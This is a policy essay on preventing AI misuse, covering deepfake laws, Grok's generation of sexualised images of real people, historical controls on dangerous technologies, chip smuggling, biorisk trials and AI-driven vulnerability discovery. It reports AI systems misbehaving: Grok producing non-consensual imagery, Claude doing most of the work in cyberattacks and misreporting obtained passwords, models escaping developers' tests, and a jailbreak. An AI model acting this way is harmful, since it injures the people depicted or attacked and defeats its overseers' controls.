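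Small developers may benefit less from better algorithms than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the most important improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over ten years, but for a training run of 10^16 operations the gain could be only 20-fold. A leading AI chip can do that many operations in about ten seconds, so the experiments are far smaller than the training of any model a criminal would want. Still, the pattern is some reason to doubt that amateurs will keep pace.

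Some of the savings also depend on access to a better model. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that much of the progress comes from better training data, including text written by stronger models. If so, companies can slow their imitators a little by watching for customers who collect answers on a large scale, as Anthropic did with the 24,000 accounts.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that if frontier capabilities spread widely, rules about them may need either the cooperation of many actors or enforcement built into the chips, which would take new technology and considerable political will. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers the extreme scenario, in which one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. In that case, governments could no longer control such models by monitoring computing power.

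### Sexual deepfakes

The ability to make sexual deepfakes spread years ago. These are realistic fake images or videos that show a real person naked or in a sexual act. Anyone has been able to download a capable image generator since 2022, and many websites and apps, often called "nudify" apps, will remove the clothes from a person in a photograph for a small fee. The harm differs from that of a cyberattack, but few other cases offer as much experience of what the law can do once a capability has spread.

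Umbach, Henry and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024). About 2.2 percent said they had been victims of such imagery, and 1.8 percent admitted to being perpetrators. In 2025 the child-protection organisation Thorn reported that about 1 in 17 Americans aged 13 to 20 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. The two surveys covered different groups, so comparing them can't show whether the problem is growing.

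The victim will probably hear of the picture within days if the perpetrator posts it in a school chat group, but she may never know about it if he keeps it on his own computer.

People who make sexual deepfakes are often easier to trace than hackers, because the culprit may well be a classmate or former partner of the victim. South Korean police caught 963 suspects in a seven-month crackdown that ended in March 2025, and 669 of them were teenagers. This is good evidence that police can find people who misuse a widely available tool if they put in enough effort. It is less clear whether the arrests deterred others. South Korea recorded about 1,200 cases in 2024, up from 180 the year before, but publicity had encouraged victims to come forward.

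### From publishers to toolmakers

Legislators first targeted the people who publish intimate deepfakes. Sharing one without consent became a crime in England and Wales in January 2024. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish one, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. An Ohio man pleaded guilty in April 2026, in what prosecutors described as the first conviction under the act. A European directive requires every EU country except Denmark to have a similar offence by June 2027.

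The TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires websites and apps that carry users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. The requirement helps even when nobody can identify the perpetrator, because the victim only has to report the image. But platforms had a year to comply, so it did not apply until May 19, 2026.

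The DEFIANCE Act, which Ng praised in *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*, would also let victims sue the perpetrators. The House never voted on the version he praised, but the Senate passed a new one in January 2026.

By then some governments had begun to act against the tools themselves. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudify websites, which had attracted 200 million visits in six months. By the following summer, ten had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. But other sites remained, and in July 2025 the publication Indicator counted 85, which together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month.

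In December 2025 the British government announced that it would criminalise creating or supplying nudification tools. It was already planning the offence that Williams and colleagues described, which covers AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. During 2026 EU legislators moved to add systems that produce non-consensual intimate images to the AI Act's list of banned practices. These measures partly restrict development, though they apply to tools with almost no legitimate use.

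### The Grok episode

In the last days of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a general-purpose chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok generated the images and posted them as public replies.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the images that Grok posted over 11 days and estimated that it had produced about 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total is uncertain, and many of the images were probably legal. For instance, the TAKE IT DOWN Act's definition of an intimate image doesn't cover a picture of a woman in a bikini, even if the picture humiliates her.

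Misuse of Grok should have been easy to notice and trace, because Grok was a hosted service, the requests were public and came from registered accounts, and the company that owned the chatbot also owned the network. But the company lacked the determination to stop it. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, on January 9. About a week later, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation, X said it would stop the chatbot from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. A company that hosts a model has the means to control misuse, but it may need pressure from regulators to do so.

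The police could not have controlled this misuse in the company's place. If only one image in a thousand had led to a complaint, they would have had 3,000 new cases from 11 days. X could refuse all such requests with a single change to its software. Ball's concern about AI agents that commit 10,000 frauds a day applies here, since the courts have to deal with misusers one at a time.

### Whether use rules failed

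Legislators sought stronger remedies against toolmakers when the most relevant existing rules had barely started, so the shift does not show that punishing users had failed. When the Grok episode began, the TAKE IT DOWN Act had been law for about seven months, nobody had yet been convicted under it, and its duty on platforms was still more than four months from taking effect. Parliament had passed a British offence of creating or requesting an intimate deepfake in June 2025, but ministers did not bring it into force until February 2026.

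South Korea tried harder than most countries to control misuse, and its experience suggests that rules on use can at least lead to arrests. No country has yet fairly tested whether such rules deter misuse. That would take several years of steady enforcement and repeated surveys of victims, because the number of police reports depends heavily on whether victims expect the police to help.

Banning nudify apps can also make sense even if the laws against users work well. In terms of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, these apps do a lot of harm and have hardly any legitimate users. The same reasoning supports making Grok refuse a narrow set of requests, because nearly all its other uses would be unaffected. It supports restricting general-purpose image generators much less, because designers and film-makers use them every day.

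Bans on nudify apps would mainly stop people who act on impulse. A 14-year-old who sees an advertisement for one may use it that evening, but would probably not install and adapt an open-weight image generator. Someone more determined can still do that at home, where no app store or AI company will notice. The laws against making and sharing the images could still be enforced against that person, but only if the police have the staff to investigate when a victim complains.

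## Can development be held back?

The police would have less misuse to deal with if developers never built the most dangerous tools. Whether a government can bring that about depends on how ambitious its aim is. It can try to stop a technology's development, slow it so that the technology arrives later, or steer it so that developers build some versions and not others. Most proposals for AI would slow or steer development, while "you can't stop progress" is an objection to stopping it. Governments and scientists have tried all three approaches with earlier technologies.

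### Atomic energy

In March 1946 the US State Department published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Five consultants wrote most of it, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and the consultants had to work out how to prevent an arms race.

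The consultants concluded that inspection by itself "will not be an adequate safeguard", even if every country promised not to build bombs and let inspectors in. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. Each government would also suspect its rivals of building plants to get a head start on a bomb, and would want plants of its own.

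The consultants proposed that an international authority take control of the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research. Any uranium mine run by a country would break the rules, so an inspector who found one would not have to ask what it was for.

The proposed international authority over atomic energy was never created. The American government took a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946, with penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its atomic bombs first. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

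Governments later settled for a plan closer to the one the consultants had rejected. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but today only nine do. The treaty slowed the spread of the bomb, and American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany also helped. But the treaty did not stop the major powers from building thousands more weapons.

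### Two pauses in biology

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and inserting DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer. Nobody could have enforced the request, but researchers appear to have complied.

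In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the paused work under precautions that grew stricter with the risk, and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar precautions mandatory for the laboratories it funded. By 1982 patients were using insulin made by altered bacteria. The pause delayed the field by less than a year, but the precautions shaped its work for much longer. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda, so Asilomar is better evidence about preventing accidents than about preventing misuse.

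The American government imposed the second pause itself. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for gain-of-function research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. The pause initially held up 21 projects, and the NIH exempted ten of them over the next three years. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a case-by-case review, and by 2019 it had let two influenza projects resume.

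This pause was easy to enforce because the government funded the work. It did not bind private or foreign laboratories, and after it ended, the research continued under closer oversight.

### Encryption

Encryption software scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. Until late 1996, American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies could freely sell only weak versions abroad, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found such a key in eight days by trying values on ordinary office and university computers.

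US export controls on encryption were hard to enforce because software is not a physical good. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and copies were soon circulating abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case. Because the rules treated printed books differently from disks, supporters later exported the program's code on paper and scanned it in Europe. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the controls.

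For about a decade, the policy probably kept strong encryption out of much everyday software, which helped American intelligence agencies. It also harmed honest users, even after it ended. In 2015, researchers discovered that attackers could trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys, because their software still supported them.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, restricts both purposes and substances. Article II counts every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the type and quantity of the chemical fit the purpose. A city may therefore buy chlorine to treat its water, but chlorine in a shell counts as a chemical weapon. The definition also covers toxic chemicals not yet invented.

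But inspectors can't see what a chemical is meant for, so the treaty also has three lists of chemicals. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on the first list, which includes the nerve agent sarin. The third list includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that factories now use to make plastics. A country must declare any plant that produces more than 30 tonnes a year of a chemical on that list, and the larger plants are open to inspection.

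The United States destroyed the world's last declared stockpile of chemical weapons in July 2023. Some governments have cheated. International investigators found that Syria's air force dropped chlorine on its own people after Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. Members did not add that agent's chemical family to the treaty's lists until the following year, but the treaty's general definition of a chemical weapon had made the agent illegal from the start. The treaty comes close to stopping a class of weapon while letting the industry that could make it continue. Gas was easier to give up because armies had found it less useful than other weapons.

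### How AI compares

The controls that held best had some of these advantages: the technology needed a scarce physical input, few people could build it, outsiders could see them building it, and nobody stood to make much money from it.

| Activity | Scarce input | Few actors | Visible | Low commercial value | Result of controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, unlike nuclear power | Slow spread |
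| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes, at the time | Short pause held |
| Exporting encryption | No | No | No | No | Government gave up most controls |
| Gain-of-function research | Partly | Yes | Yes, through grants | Yes | Pause held for funded work |
| Making chemical weapons | Partly | Few states, many factories | Partly | Yes, unlike the chemicals | Declared stocks gone, some cheating |
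| Training a frontier AI model | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | See below |
| Copying a released AI model | No | No | No | No | See below |

Only a few companies can afford the chips to train a frontier model, which makes development easier to restrict. Compliance is harder to verify, because satellite images can show a data centre but not whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. The biggest obstacle is commercial value. The biologists who agreed on limits to recombinant DNA research at Asilomar in 1975 didn't have to persuade shareholders to give up billions of dollars, as AI companies would.

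None of the four advantages applies to copying a released model, just as none applies to encryption. AI controls are therefore most likely to work, if they work at all, before a company publishes the weights. However, five cases are too few to show which advantage matters most, and an authority can sometimes create an advantage, as the NIH did by making its money a scarce input.

### Chips and smugglers

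Advanced chips are AI's scarcest input, and the United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. China has found them hard to replace. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that in 2026 Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States, and reports that Chinese AI companies routinely acknowledge shortages.

China has also obtained many chips illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought in the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, which date from 2022, through the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total of about 2 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is inferred to have been smuggled undetected.

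Trade records are consistent with chip smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. The gap could have other causes, but *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also identified shipments through Southeast Asia and purchases by universities as likely routes.

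The best-known case is Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that it spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers, which Alibaba and other Chinese companies then rented. American investigators suspect that some of the chips also went to China. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and no record of running data centres. Chris McGuire explains in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that suppliers needed no licence to ship chips to Megaspeed because it was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put the company on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

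Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long denied that there was evidence of smuggling. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time he acknowledged that smuggled chips had reached China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written testimony, he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). His admission is more credible because it went against his company's interests. But McGuire notes that Huang would not or could not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, so the testimony does little to narrow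 Epoch AI's range.

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country and use them remotely. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely used chips probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power. In November 2026 the administration banned large rentals of this kind and began requiring licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

The US government has also loosened the controls. A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H100. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the rule could let up to a million chips into China, giving Chinese AI companies about four times as many as the country could make that year, adjusted for computing power. AI's commercial value matters here because the company that sells the restricted product earns a great deal from it and can lobby against the controls.

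The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers but have not stopped them. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so if DeepSeek or Z.ai takes longer to match the frontier, ordinary criminals such as extortionists also have to wait longer for a model that good to download. Nobody has measured how much of the present lag is due to the controls.

### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

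The American government can act much faster against a model that an American company hosts. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

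The letter gave no details of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that someone had shown officials a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a program's code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that applying this standard for recalls would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, and officials may have known more than they disclosed. The department lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

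Commentators have since disagreed about whether the United States now licenses AI models. President Trump's order of June 2 invited companies to show the government their models before release, but expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the review as voluntary and warns that developers could decline to take part. An article on Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress, and that the courts would have blocked any attempt.

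Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does, because the June order is an implicit threat to every other developer. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with very different politics, reached the same conclusion as Conner that month in *What Should Be Done* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, but the network's sources said officials were dictating which companies got access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

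By October the administration had still not published its framework. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. The framework is not legally a licensing scheme, but a company that watched Anthropic lose two products overnight would be unwise to treat it as voluntary and has good reason to wait for permission before a release. An ordinary licence comes with published criteria and usually a right of appeal, and the company has neither protection here.

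However, the episode is weak evidence about whether development can be held back, because the order restricted access to two finished models. Anthropic kept the weights and could go on training new models.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

A company can hold back its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Two months later, Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

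*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to one stage of training postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6 percent of the delay. The estimate comes from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is probably small because Anthropic's other research continued during the delay, and anything its researchers learn in that time can go into the next model.

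Lifland expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop its successors. Anthropic is trying one of 14 days. If that wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress that Lifland expects, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and would delay the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they depend on a contested theory of how quickly AI will come to improve itself.

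Lifland mainly worries about AI systems escaping control, but the estimates matter for misuse too. Five extra months might help a hospital replace its old software, but three days would not. The pretraining delay could still reduce misuse if the improved security prevents someone from stealing the weights.

### Rivals and treaties

Amodei regards slowing down as necessary but stopping or pausing as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which also warns that each company and country faces strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

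The choice countries face over AI development resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two countries can each restrain development or race. If both restrain it, each gets a benefit worth 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race and end up with 1 instead of 3.

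The employees did not conclude that nothing could be done. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, because a treaty with inspections can change the payoffs. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, and the other country then starts racing too, which leaves the cheat with 1. The expected value of cheating is:

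4 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 4 − 3*p*

If winning the race is worth 4, cheating is worse than honest restraint, which is worth 3, once the probability *p* that inspectors catch a cheat exceeds one-third. If winning is worth 10, cheating is worth 10 − 9*p*, and inspectors must catch more than 78 percent of cheats to make restraint the better choice. Inspections therefore have to be better when countries believe AI is more valuable.

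Inspectors could count the chips used to train AI. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are working on, so that inspectors could check a sample of chips against a developer's account of its training. This might answer the 1946 objection that an inspector cannot tell a dangerous use of a plant from a harmless one. However, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Ten thousand leading chips could reach SB 1047's threshold in about four months, and that number is only 1.5 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China. Chip smuggling therefore weakens a future treaty as well as the present controls.

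Lifland wants the United States to pause first, to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei also wants talks with China, but would keep the export controls and continue building in the meantime. Lifland's plan leaves America worse off than Amodei's if China refuses, but it gives China more reason to believe that America will hold back.

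The incentives look better for a treaty limited to misuse. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals too, but both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. Similarly, neither Washington nor Beijing gains when a terrorist group learns to make a virus that could spread to both countries. They could agree to bar companies in both countries from publishing the weights of any model with that ability. Public releases are visible, so this ban would be far easier to check than a limit on training. The two governments would still have to agree on how to test for the ability, and Chinese companies that win customers by publishing their models would have to accept the loss.

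## How severe is the harm, and does defence keep up?

Companies would lose customers under a treaty that bars them from publishing dangerous models, and under most other ways of preventing misuse. Whether preventing misuse is worth that loss depends on how bad the harm can get and how much of it defenders can stop.

If 10,000 fraudsters each steal $10,000 in a year, they take $100 million in total. The police catch some of them, banks refund some of the victims, and investigators use the first few hundred cases to prevent later ones. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone releases an engineered virus that does $100 billion of damage, the expected harm from the virus is the same $100 million a year. But the deaths it causes can't be reversed, there are no earlier cases to learn from, and the culprit may not care about prison. Punishment and repair are therefore better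 suited to the frauds, while nearly all the useful work against the virus has to happen before its release.

### How many attacks to expect

Suppose an AI model has 10 million users and one in a million of them wants to kill a great many people. Bostrom guessed that a similar share of humanity would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. If each of these people has a 1 percent chance of succeeding in a given year, the expected number of successful attacks that year is:

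10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 0.01 = 0.1

That is one attack every ten years on average. The table shows how the figure changes with wider access, better safeguards and stronger defences.

| Situation | Would-be attackers the model helps | Chance that each succeeds | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Ten times as many users | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Safeguards turn away 90% of would-be attackers | 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
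| Defences stop four-fifths of attacks that would have succeeded | 10 | 0.2% | 0.02 |
| All three changes together | 10 | 0.2% | 0.02 |

A tenfold increase in users cancels out safeguards that stop nine attackers in ten. If half of the nine people the safeguards block get the same help from an open-weight model, the expected number rises from 0.01 to 0.055, while the figure for stronger defences stays at 0.02. The table has no row for punishment because the threat of prison does not deter people like these, although police can still stop a plot if they uncover it in time.

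The inputs are invented, and it will take a long time to correct them from experience. With 0.1 expected attacks a year, there is a 74 percent chance that three years pass without an attack, so legislators could learn very little from a few years without one. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as experiments that measure how much AI helps a beginner.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

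*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biology or a related subject.

Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological answers. Both groups worked on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Nobody taught them how. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

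The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks, which together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four participants with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five without AI (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The other results slightly favour AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The lower end would mean that AI makes success less likely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

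For the three central tasks together, the same analysis gave a factor of 1.32, with an upper limit of 2.35. If each of the ten would-be attackers above had a 1 percent chance without AI, the expected number of attacks would rise from 0.1 to 0.13 on the best estimate and to about 0.24 at the upper limit. These figures are only a rough guide, because the trial supplied the laboratory and the materials. Kapoor and Narayanan point out for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a real attacker also has to obtain materials and specialised equipment, and that AI may help less with those.

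The trial turned out to be too small. Its designers expected about 19 percent of the internet group to complete the central tasks, but far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. By a standard calculation, a new trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate.

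The models tested are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since models and people's skill in using them are both improving. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot in mid-2025 did not give beginners the skills of a virologist, but weak evidence about what a beginner could do with a model from late 2026, or what a trained biologist could do with any model.

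### Thresholds for biological risk

AI companies test their own models before release and publish the results in a report called a system card. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

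In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and adds that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic put Opus 5 in the same category. In the later card for Mythos 5.1, it concludes "with some uncertainty" that this model also falls between the two thresholds.

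The CB-1 judgement and the trial seem to conflict because they measure different things. The trial measured the hands-on work that beginners finished in eight weeks. A company has to decide whether a newer model could help somebody, and a cautious one will treat the model as dangerous before anyone has proved that it is.

A company that evaluates its own product also has a reason to be lenient. In its *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR asks for new tests and independent evaluation. To MCNAIR's knowledge, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026.

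The thresholds matter less in practice than they appear to. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* observes that Anthropic adopted protective measures for both dangers although it judged that its model had reached only CB-1. It proposes intermediate warning levels, based on which obstacles a model removes for an attacker. These would also help a regulator, because a rule that takes effect only at CB-2 would leave precautions entirely to the companies during the long period before a model reaches that threshold.

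### A hundred thousand software flaws

There is far more data on computer security. Researchers list publicly known software flaws in a shared catalogue, where each gets a CVE number. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by November 13, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, about twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search code for flaws.

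Attackers use very few of these flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) compared the number of flaws that attackers were newly known to be using with the number newly published. The ratio was 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023. Attackers used flaws found with AI at about the same rate, 14 of 1,061, or 1.3 percent.

But the ratio fell because published flaws rose 45 percent in six months while exploited flaws rose 10 percent, so attackers were still using more flaws than before. VulnCheck's figure was still about 1.4 percent in November. If it stays there while the number of published flaws doubles, the number exploited will double too. Garrity also cautions that attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it is published, so it is too early to say whether exploitation will catch up.

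Google's figures are less reassuring. The company counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 212, two-thirds more than in 2025. Google's and VulnCheck's totals are both rising, though Google's are much lower, which suggests that the two companies count different things.

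Google attributes the increase mainly to flaws that the software's makers had already repaired. A criminal can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the repair changed, which helps them attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to make this comparison faster.

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs (2026), *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). It fixed another 1,093 in November, compared with about 100 a month a year earlier (Krebs (2026), *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). Microsoft credits AI with finding many of these flaws. It knew of only one flaw in each batch that attackers were already using, which suggests that it is finding the flaws in its own software well before criminals do.

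### Found but not fixed

Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and they can't repair flaws at Microsoft's pace. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in such software, mostly through Project Glasswing, its programme of early access for defenders. By November 2 it had reported 37,966 findings in total and listed 7,349 of them in the ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's breakdown of the list:

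| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Not yet reported to the maintainers | 193 |
| Reported to the maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is too harsh in calling this a "staggering failure". Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, in some cases without ever replying to the report. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft found and fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain some of the tone.

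Even so, 629 repairs are only about 12 percent of the 5,087 findings that the dashboard lists as reported. A shortage of people to do the work slows both reporting and repair. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) disclosed that the company's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Anthropic now sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them, which leaves the checking to these volunteers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had examined 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November and found that 19 described no security flaw.

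Delay in fixing software flaws is getting more dangerous because a flaw that one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this as the reason for cutting the company's wait before making a serious flaw public from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. But if different models keep finding the same flaws, each repair probably removes one that an attacker would have found, and the supply of easy targets should shrink.

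### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work in the cyberattacks the company reported in November 2025. People stepped in only for a few decisions. The attackers got into only a small number of their targets, and some of the passwords that Claude's output listed as obtained did not work.

Less skilled criminals have benefited too. In August 2025 Anthropic described a person who sold ransomware online and seemed unable to write it without Claude. In February 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries in just over a month. The intruder mostly guessed weak passwords on login pages that were open to the internet. When a network was well defended, they moved on to an easier one.

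In October 2026 the credit-rating agency Moody's judged that AI agents could already break into systems within days. It based this on models that had escaped from their developers' tests, and knew of no publicly documented campaign by real attackers on that scale. It expected the main obstacles, expensive computing and restricted access to the best models, to be temporary (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

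### Why hospitals are worse off than Microsoft
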